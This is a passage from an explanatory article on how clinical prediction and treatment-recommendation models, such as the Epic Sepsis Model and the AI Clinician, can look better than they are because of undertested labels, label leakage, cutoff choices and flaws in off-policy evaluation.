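If the test set comes from the same records, the recommender appears to work equally well for both groups. Its apparent specificity is also about 95% in each. It actually misses 250 sick patients in group B and 90 in group A. But only 25 of the 250 and 45 of the 90 are labeled as sick in the test set, so group B appears to have fewer missed patients than group A.

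The test set can also favour the worse of two recommenders. A competitor might flag 90% of all sick patients, tested or not, and, like the original recommender, 5% of healthy ones. In group B it would flag 675 people, of whom 450 are sick, so its actual positive predictive value would be 67%. But only 225 of those sick patients have a positive label, so the value would appear to be 33%. The original recommender flags 475 people in group B, and its value appears to be 47% but is actually 53%. A hospital that compared the two on these records would count the competitor's 200 extra correct flags as false alarms.

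If clinicians then follow the original recommender, they will order even fewer tests for people like the untested patients in group B. Those decisions create more negative labels, which developers may use to train the next version. Chang and colleagues describe this as a harmful feedback loop.

### When undertesting creates a gap between groups

Undertesting does not always make a model work worse for one group than another. Chang and colleagues derived conditions under which the performance gap disappears, using the AUROC within each group and a version that compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in the other.

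If both groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same characteristics carry the same risk, no gap arises between the groups because the model cannot tell them apart. The missing cases in group B lower the model's risk estimates for everyone, which can still harm patients. In the example, only 700 of the 1,000 sick patients have a positive label, so a model that matched the labels would predict an average risk of 7% instead of 10%.

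The groups may instead differ in how many high-risk patients they contain, while the same characteristics carry the same risk in each group. The effect of undertesting then depends on which group clinicians undertest. Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten characteristics and assumed that clinicians tested everyone above a risk threshold and a few of the others. The gap between the groups grew when they raised the threshold for the higher-risk group alone, but the difference in AUROC never exceeded 0.01 when they raised it for the lower-risk group alone. Most of the sick patients were in the higher-risk group, so undertesting that group produced many more false negative labels.

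The same characteristics can also carry different risks in different groups. For instance, a heart attack may cause different symptoms in women and men. Chang and colleagues prove that a model given each patient's group can still rank patients correctly if clinicians miss only the lowest-risk sick patients in each group. But if clinicians look for the typical male symptoms in everyone, they may miss women at high risk, and the model can learn to rank those women too low. In simulations, the gaps widened as the groups' patterns of disease became less alike.

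These results assume that tests are perfect and that the recorded characteristics predict the disease without error, so they show how the mechanism works but not how large its effect is in hospitals. Chang and colleagues could check their models against whether each patient truly had the disease because they had simulated the patients, but a hospital doesn't have that information for patients it never tested.

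In MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from a Boston hospital, Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison covered 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients. This does not prove that Black patients were undertested, because the two groups may have differed in risk. But researchers who treat missing tests as negative results in this database may give the two groups labels of unequal quality.

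### The Epic Sepsis Model and its first labels

The time on a label can also record what clinicians did, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed it on data from three healthcare organisations. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

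University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that Epic labelled patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing practices vary and that "clinicians miss sepsis". A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised might have neither a billing code nor an intervention. The training data would then label this patient as not having sepsis, and a test set labelled the same way would count the absence of an alert as correct.

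Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of US health agencies, counted only scores from before the patient met that definition, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

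According to the University of Michigan, Singh said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic's figure could correctly measure how well the model predicted what clinicians would do and what hospitals would bill for, but hospitals wanted a warning about patients whose sepsis their staff had not yet noticed.

### Why the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.47

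Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the accuracy score depended on timing. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest risk score within a chosen period, then repeated the calculation with shorter periods.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
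|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test as a sign of treatment. The last two are diagnostic tests, but an order for either suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

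A hypothetical patient has a sepsis model score of 4 when a doctor orders a lactate test at 10:00. The doctor orders antibiotics at 10:30, and the score rises to 7. The patient meets the sepsis criteria at 11:15, and by evening the score is 20. With an alert threshold of 6, the model detects this patient if researchers count scores from the whole stay or only those up to 11:15. If they stop at 10:00, before anyone had acted, the model misses the patient.

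Whole-stay scores include the hours after the diagnosis, when the record is full of abnormal results and treatments. A high score then is no use as an early warning. Stopping when a patient formally meets the sepsis criteria removes those hours, but clinicians often act earlier. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one sign of treatment appeared before the criteria were met. Many of the scores that seemed to predict sepsis therefore came after a clinician had begun to respond to it.

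The Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat sepsis could raise the score. This is an example of label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

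An alert between a blood test and the first treatment could still be useful, since a doctor who orders a test has not yet decided to treat. But when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was only 0.55. It was 0.53 when the cutoff was the blood culture alone and 0.61 when it was fluids alone.

Leakage does not account for the whole drop, because earlier scores also use less information. The typical record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data may therefore explain much of the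 drop, and reliance on clinicians' actions may explain some of the rest.

Using each patient's highest score probably affects the AUROC too. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, so over the whole stay the sepsis group had about three times as long to reach a high score. But half of them met the sepsis criteria within 5 hours. When the researchers counted only scores from before the criteria were met, the sepsis group had far less time than the others, whose scores counted until discharge. Even random scores would produce an AUROC above 0.5 over the whole stay and below 0.5 with the earlier cutoff. This may help explain how a model could do slightly worse than chance.

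The study covered one medical centre, but other studies also found that the alerts came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

### The 2026 review and Epic's response

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools. The three studies of the sepsis model covered 11 sites and had a combined AUROC of 0.65. Results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and even the highest was below Epic's reported range. The reviewers suggest several reasons for the shortfall, including overfitting to the development data and differences between hospitals.

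The choice of cut-off also affects this average. The review used Kamran and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62, which was calculated from scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Using their whole-stay figure of 0.87 or their pre-treatment figure of 0.47 would have changed the combined estimate for the same model and patients.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply, which pointed out that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. The company said that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients and that researchers had independently validated it in four health systems. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director also defends the model by citing customers' reports of faster antibiotics and fewer sepsis deaths, which are claims about patient outcomes rather than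 accuracy.

Epic had changed both the model and its labels. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) describes company documents in which Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use and replaced its definition of sepsis onset with a more widely accepted one. Version 2 uses a large collection of decision trees, and its developers trained it to predict sepsis under the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

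### Does version 2 anticipate clinicians?

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the validation that Epic cited, covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems, each of which had adapted version 2 to its own patients. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same visits, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and version 2 did better at every site.

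This is good evidence that version 2 does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions. When it correctly flagged a patient, the median lead time before clinicians' first response ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. But false alarms remained common. At a threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Even here, the results depended on what clinicians had ordered. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores without one vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the AUROC does not cover them. These patients, for whom the model had no reliable score before sepsis began, made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

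In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The hospitals had trained the model on their own earlier patients and ran it without showing clinicians the scores. The researchers compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
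|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model and the visits were the same each time, so the differences in AUROC came from the labels and their timing. The definitions ranked differently on positive predictive value than on AUROC. Positive predictive value was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition than any of the others.

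Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test, counting only scores from before the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, and found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 or Adult Sepsis Event. They contrast this with the sharp drop for version 1. But a culture or antibiotics already set the onset time under Sepsis-3, so stopping at those orders removes few scores that the main analysis had included, which makes the result weaker evidence than it looks. Under SEP-1, which does not time sepsis by treatment, the AUROC fell slightly. When the researchers stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above chance.

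The overall figure of 0.89 also cannot be compared directly with the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found for version 1. About 68% of the visits in the newer study were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of these patients were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The comparison by Wong and colleagues is more informative because both versions scored the same patients.

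Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that the method of counting still matters a great deal. They studied version 2, without local training, in 31,951 hospital stays. When they used one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86. That score was the highest from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

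Tuttle and colleagues argue that choosing a patient's score based on when sepsis later began makes the model look better than it is, since nobody at the bedside knows that time. This method also discards earlier false alarms in patients who went on to develop sepsis. Their hourly figure is not conclusive, however, because Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, over a twelve-hour period, and found AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85 with locally adapted models.

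### What the newer labels still leave out

Sepsis-3 is a better label than a billing code, but computers can identify it in records only from what clinicians did. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. They acknowledge that this excluded any sepsis that clinicians never treated. They therefore counted a version 2 alert for such a patient as a false alarm and the absence of an alert as a correct negative.

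The same gap limits what a fairness audit can find. Wong and colleagues compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. Their audit is informative about patients whose sepsis clinicians recognised and treated. If clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients would count as healthy, as in the example of groups A and B.

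An alert can help create the label that makes it count as correct. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, because the four health systems were already using its alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 replaced version 1, which makes a large effect less likely. But version 1 had also sent alerts, so the comparison cannot show what the rate would have been without alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

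The recorded onset can also be too late to guide treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted the onset perfectly could still lead to late treatment if clinicians waited until then to act.

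Researchers disagree on how to calculate the onset of sepsis. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared three interpretations of the Sepsis-3 definition in one intensive care database. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the interpretation. Changing the onset time altered the AUROC by up to 6%, while the best prediction method gained 1% to 5% over the others. A developer could therefore raise the score more by choosing a favourable interpretation than by building a better model.

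Physicians can instead read each patient's full record and judge whether sepsis was present, which Wong and colleagues regard as the standard for checking automated labels. To find untreated cases, the reviewers would have to include patients who had no cultures or antibiotics. They would still depend on what the staff measured and wrote down, and the record may contain little about a patient whom nobody examined closely. When a laboratory test can establish whether a patient has the condition, a hospital can get better labels by testing a random sample of the patients whom clinicians would not otherwise test.

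## Timing errors in treatment records and the scores that hide them

Researchers can check a sepsis alert against a label, however imperfect, but they have no such label for a recommended dose. If a doctor gave a patient a litre of fluid and the software would have given half a litre, the record contains only the result of the full litre. To score the software, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared on its recommendations. That estimate can be badly wrong if the data misrepresent what the doctor knew when making each decision.

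### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known recommender of this kind is the AI Clinician, which proposes doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) estimated that the system's choices were on average better than the doctors'.

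The AI Clinician was built with reinforcement learning, in which a computer searches for the rule, called a policy, that earns the most reward over a series of decisions. A program can find a good policy for a game by trial and error, but letting one experiment freely on patients with sepsis would be unethical, so Komorowski and colleagues derived their policy from old records.

The researchers took 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into 4-hour windows. For each window they summarised 48 variables, averaging measurements such as heart rate and adding up others such as urine output. An algorithm sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a "state" that a patient could be in. The action in a window was the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. Each had five levels, including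 none, which made 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers then counted how often patients in a given state who received a given treatment moved to each other state, died or went home. From these counts, they calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the system from recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried. They built 500 versions of the system from different random portions of the data and kept the one with the best estimated result, allowing for uncertainty.

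They tested this version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, using survival to hospital discharge as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average but more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. They estimated the 84.5 from patients whom doctors had treated without the AI Clinician's advice.

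The study also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The vasopressor dose was close to the recommendation 58% of the time, but patients received a vasopressor only 17% of the time. So at least 41% of the time, the patient received no vasopressor and the software recommended little or none. Such patients are usually less ill and more likely to survive, whatever the software recommends.

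### Weighting the patients who happened to match

The AI Clinician's score came from weighted importance sampling, a common form of off-policy evaluation, which scores a new rule on past records. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new rule would have, and less to the others. A patient's weight is a product with one factor for each window:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) ÷ b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

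Here s is the patient's state in a window and a is the treatment the patient actually received. π is the probability that the new rule would choose that treatment in that state, and b is the probability that the doctors would. If G is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the rule is the weighted average:

estimated value = sum of (w × G) ÷ sum of w

Suppose four patients each spend two windows in intensive care, and doctors give or withhold a drug with equal probability. The new rule makes its preferred choice 90% of the time and the other choice 10%. Each window multiplies the weight by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 if the doctor made the rule's preferred choice, and by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 otherwise. The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death.

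| Patient | First window | Second window | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Match | Match | 3.24 | 100 |
| B | Match | No match | 0.36 | 100 |
| C | No match | Match | 0.36 | 0 |
| D | No match | No match | 0.04 | 0 |

The weights add up to 4, and the estimated value is (324 + 36) ÷ 4 = 90. Half of the patients survived under the doctors, so the new rule appears to raise survival from 50% to 90%. But most of that estimate comes from patient A. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 16 ÷ 10.76, or about 1.5 patients.

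Longer stays make the problem worse. Over 72 hours, or 18 four-hour windows, a patient whose treatment matched the new rule every time would have a weight of about 39,000, and each mismatch would divide that by nine. If the rule always makes the same choice in a given state, one mismatch reduces the weight to zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that the method then discards every patient whose treatment did not match the rule throughout. If doctors had a 50% chance of matching the rule in each of 20 windows, about one patient in a million would remain. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues scored a softened version of their policy, which followed the original policy's recommendation 99% of the time.

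Sun and Tang (2025) show in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* how few patients can remain in practice. Their test set contained roughly 2,750 intensive care stays. When they divided these stays into 1-hour windows, the effective sample size for their more stable group of policies was between 26 and 50. The policy with an effective sample size of 26 had the highest estimated survival, 97.6% compared with 94.1% for the doctors. Across many candidate policies in the validation data, estimated survival was likewise close to 100% when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew.

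### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, does not need patients who matched the rule from beginning to end. It trains a model to predict Q(s, a), the total future reward for a patient who receives treatment a in state s and whose later treatment follows the new rule. The training repeatedly adjusts the predictions until they satisfy, as nearly as possible:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

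Here r is the reward in this window, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the rule's choice in that state. The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The rule's score is the average prediction for patients at the start of their stay.

As an example, a rule might give a vasopressor when blood pressure is low and withhold it when pressure is stable. In the last window of the records, 95% of stable patients without the drug survived, as did 70% of patients with low pressure who received it. In the window before, 60% of the patients with low pressure who received the drug became stable, and 40% still had low pressure. The value of giving the drug in that earlier window is therefore a survival rate of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. The method combines pieces of different patients' records, so it uses far more of the data than importance weighting does.

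This calculation is valid only if the state contains everything relevant about the patient. Patients who became stable after treatment may be frailer than patients who were stable all along, and the 95% may be too high for them. The model also has to estimate the value of treatments that doctors rarely gave in a particular state. If the estimate is too high, the formula carries the error back to every earlier decision that leads to that state.

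### Why withholding treatment can score well

Suppose a hospital has 900 moderately ill patients, of whom 5% die, and 100 critically ill patients, of whom 50% die despite treatment. Doctors give a vasopressor to all the critically ill patients and to none of the others, and 90.5% of all patients survive. Researchers then evaluate a rule that never gives a vasopressor. The evaluation gives the critically ill patients zero weight because they all received a treatment the rule would not choose. Estimated survival under the rule is therefore 95%, based only on the 900 moderately ill patients. If every critically ill patient would have died without the drug, true survival under the rule would be 85.5%.

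Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so the records contain almost no evidence against a rule that does. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, a 2021 paper on sepsis treatment, gives this as a reason to avoid off-policy evaluation altogether. One exception is when a family decides to end treatment. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment seemed to have been withdrawn, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. That was reasonable, but it left even fewer records of what happens to very ill patients without the drugs.

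Critics led by Russell Jeter pointed out in 2019 that a rule that gave no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions in the AI Clinician study. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the weighting discards patients who received any drug, so it evaluates the no-drug rule only on the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score. If the bias were prominent, they argued, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

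The reply makes the crudest form of the error unlikely for the AI Clinician, but it does not show that the score of 84.5 was right. A policy can give plenty of vasopressor overall and still choose badly for the patients whom the weighting discards. The researchers themselves wrote that little can be inferred about decisions where the policy and the doctors differ, which are the decisions a new policy would change.

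Rare treatments can also look good by chance. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another criticism from 2019, that the learning method may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. The usual treatments for these patients have consistently low rewards because many of the patients die, while rare treatments have so little data that their estimated rewards are sometimes high by chance. Suppose half of these patients die whatever the treatment, and doctors have tried each of ten unusual treatments on six patients. The chance that at least four of the six survive is 34% for any one treatment, but more than 98% for at least one of the ten. A method that picks the treatment with the highest estimated reward would probably choose one that did well by chance.

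Komorowski and colleagues answered that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had. Testing a policy on new patients helps expose unusual treatments that looked good by chance, because the same luck is unlikely to repeat, but only if enough of the new patients received those treatments.

### Severity that the records do not contain

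Both methods also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. A doctor at the bedside may notice cold, mottled skin or confusion that never reaches the dataset. Suppose 200 patients are in the same recorded state, but 100 of them look well and 100 look ill. Whatever dose they get, 10% of those who look well will die, as will 40% of those who look ill. Doctors give a high dose to 80 who look ill and 20 who look well.

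| | Looked well | Looked ill | Deaths | Survival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High dose | 20 | 80 | 34 | 66% |
| Low dose | 80 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

In the dataset, doctors appear to choose between the doses with equal probability, so every low-dose patient gets the same weight. A rule that always gives the low dose has an estimated survival of 84% but a true survival of 75%, the same as the doctors'. The bias can also favour treatment. If doctors withhold a drug from patients they consider beyond help, those who receive it will seem to benefit even if the drug does nothing.

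Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that such a gap in the data is harmless only if the correct weight for each treatment is the same for all the patient histories that the records merge. In the example, the correct weights differ. Doctors gave the low dose to 80% of the patients who looked well, so each of those who got it should count 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times. They gave it to only 20% of the patients who looked ill, so each of those who got it should count 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. These weights give the correct estimate of 75%, but the analyst cannot apply them without knowing who looked ill.

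An analyst who knew that the doctors' probabilities were 80% and 20% still could not tell which 20 of the 100 low-dose patients had looked ill. If all 16 deaths were among those 20, their survival was 20% and the other 80 patients' survival was 100%, so giving all 200 patients the low dose would lead to 60% survival. If all 16 were among the 80 who looked well, the figure would be 90%. More data would reduce random error, but even a million patients in the same proportions would leave this range unchanged.

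### One 4-hour window by hand

The same loss of information can happen to measurements that the hospital did record, if researchers summarise them over too long a period. Consider a patient whose average blood pressure was 75 between 04:00 and 08:00. (The figures are mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury, which doctors often try to keep above 65.) In the next window, nurses record the following:

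| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Pressure 72 |
| 09:30 | Pressure 52 |
| 09:40 | Doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:30 | Pressure 70 |
| 11:30 | Pressure 78 |

The doctor gave the drug because the pressure had fallen to 52, and it then recovered. The four readings average 68. The average between 12:00 and 16:00 is 77.

If researchers pair the drug with the summary of the time window in which it was given, the data show a patient with a pressure of 68 who received a vasopressor and then had a pressure of 77. But the 68 includes two readings taken after the drug had begun to work, so part of the drug's effect appears in the data as part of the reason for giving it.

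An identical patient who did not receive the drug, and whose pressure stayed at 50 for the rest of the window, would have an average of 56. The two patients were equally ill at 09:30, but the data put them in different states. The treated patient is grouped with people with a pressure of 68, most of whom never had a crisis and so tend to do better. The treated patients in the state with a pressure of 56 are often those in whom the drug failed. In both states the drug looks worse than it is, and a model could learn that error.

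One remedy, which Sun and Tang use, is to pair each treatment with the previous window's measurements, so that no reading can include the treatment's effects. In the example, however, the data would then contain a patient with a comfortable pressure of 75 who received a vasopressor, after which the average pressure fell to 68. The fall to 52 led the doctor to give the drug, but it now appears to be a result of the drug.

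| Version of events | Pressure before the drug | Pressure after the drug |
|---|---:|---:|
| What happened | 52 | 70, then 78 |
| Drug paired with its own window | 68 | 77 |
| Drug paired with the previous window | 75 | 68 |

Laboratory results can create another timing error. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the AI Clinician had some results earlier than doctors would have had them. If a nurse takes blood at 11:45 and the laboratory reports the result at 12:40, data that list the result at 11:45 make it available 55 minutes too early.

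### How common the misalignment is

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Off by a beat*, found that about 80% of the sepsis studies they checked paired a treatment with measurements that included its effects. This misalignment led to the wrong treatment in nearly half of patient states, and test data with the same fault hid the problem.

In the example, test data can hide the timing error. If researchers process the test records in the same way as the training records, the test patient's record also shows a pressure of 68 when the doctor gives the drug. A policy that recommends a vasopressor at 68 matches the doctor, so it receives a high weight and the patient's survival raises its score. At the bedside at 09:35, the average for the whole window is not yet available, and the latest reading is 52. The score doesn't measure what the policy would recommend from that reading.

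Checks on the model itself can miss the fault for the same reason. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported using the AI Clinician's model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own treatment choices. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data, and length of stay was also very close. This shows that the model reproduces the summarised data it was built from. A model built on misaligned windows could pass the same test, because it would reproduce the misaligned sequence and the deaths at the end of it.

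### What happened in insulin treatment

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often time windows distort real records and how much this harms a policy. They studied insulin because doctors and nurses adjust it in response to blood glucose, and because a well-tested simulator exists. They also reviewed 50 studies that applied reinforcement learning to health records. Of these, 43 divided the data into regular time steps. Only three tested their policies prospectively in people and two in a simulator, while the other 45 evaluated them entirely on past data.

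Frost and colleagues first examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions in the MIMIC-IV database. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, with a typical delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a decrease or a stop, with a typical delay of 8 minutes. They divided the records into windows of one to four hours and paired each treatment with the previous window's measurements, as in the remedy above.

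More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single window, so the reading that had prompted the change in insulin appeared to come after it. The methods section defines this figure as a share of all pairs, although the abstract can be read as describing only pairs that shared a window. Such a high share is unsurprising because the delays were short. If two events are 14 minutes apart, a boundary between 1-hour windows falls between them about 23% of the time, and a boundary between 4-hour windows about 6%. Averaging also hid many episodes of high or low glucose, and some windows merged several insulin decisions into one.

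Real records cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different policy, so Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. Its 30 virtual patients were ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The researchers used 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A fairly good but imperfect program acted as the clinician and adjusted the insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

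This produced 10 million steps of data, which the researchers prepared in four ways. One version kept the original decision times. Another treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, even when the dose had just continued. The other two averaged the data over 2-hour and 4-hour windows. The researchers trained three kinds of policy on each version, one that imitated the simulated clinician and two designed to improve on it. They repeated every training run 50 times. The policies then treated each of the six test patients for up to 48 hours. The reward depended on keeping glucose in a healthy range, with a heavy penalty if it became dangerously high or low.

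With the original decision times, both methods that aimed to improve on the simulated clinician did so. Performance fell as the windows grew longer. All the policies trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, some of them up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. None of the policies trained on 2-hour windows beat the simulated clinician. The 10-minute windows produced only a modest improvement with one method. Frost and colleagues suggest that policies trained on them came to depend on frequent chances to adjust the dose, which a busy ward does not offer.

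Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate for policies trained and evaluated on the original times or on 10-minute steps, but for policies trained on 2-hour and 4-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. It suggested that these policies were much better than the simulated clinician, when they only matched it or did worse. A research team with only the windowed records would have seemed to have good reason to begin a trial in patients.

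The size of these effects may not carry over to hospitals. Frost and colleagues note that their simulator supplied fewer kinds of measurement than a real patient record, which may have made the policies more sensitive to lost information. The intervals between decisions were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The study tested only methods that learn directly from recorded decisions, without first building a model of how patients respond. It therefore did not cover methods like the AI Clinician, which built such a model from its counts.

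The simulator also made off-policy evaluation easier than it would be in a hospital, because the simulated clinician acted only on information in the dataset. A real doctor might also respond to something unrecorded, such as mottled skin. The accurate scores on the original times therefore do not show that fitted Q-evaluation would be accurate on hospital records with good timestamps. The experiment is most convincing as evidence that timing errors alone can reverse the verdict on a policy.

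### Would shorter windows be enough?

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that a four-hour window is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to capture rapid changes. Most later sepsis studies kept that length. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, in which 5.9% of patients died. They trained policies at each length and evaluated every policy on test data at all four lengths, converting the doses to make the treatments comparable.

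Sun and Tang concluded that policies trained on 1-hour and 2-hour windows performed best overall when training used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. When the estimate changed during training, the pattern differed and the results were less stable. Even with the fixed estimate, the advantage is hard to distinguish from chance, because the 95% confidence interval for survival included the doctors' 94.1% in 15 of the 16 combinations of training and test window. The scores were retrospective, so they cannot show whether any of the policies would have helped patients. Sun and Tang also had to exclude stays of less than eight hours, and they warn that the policies' doses differed substantially from the doctors'.

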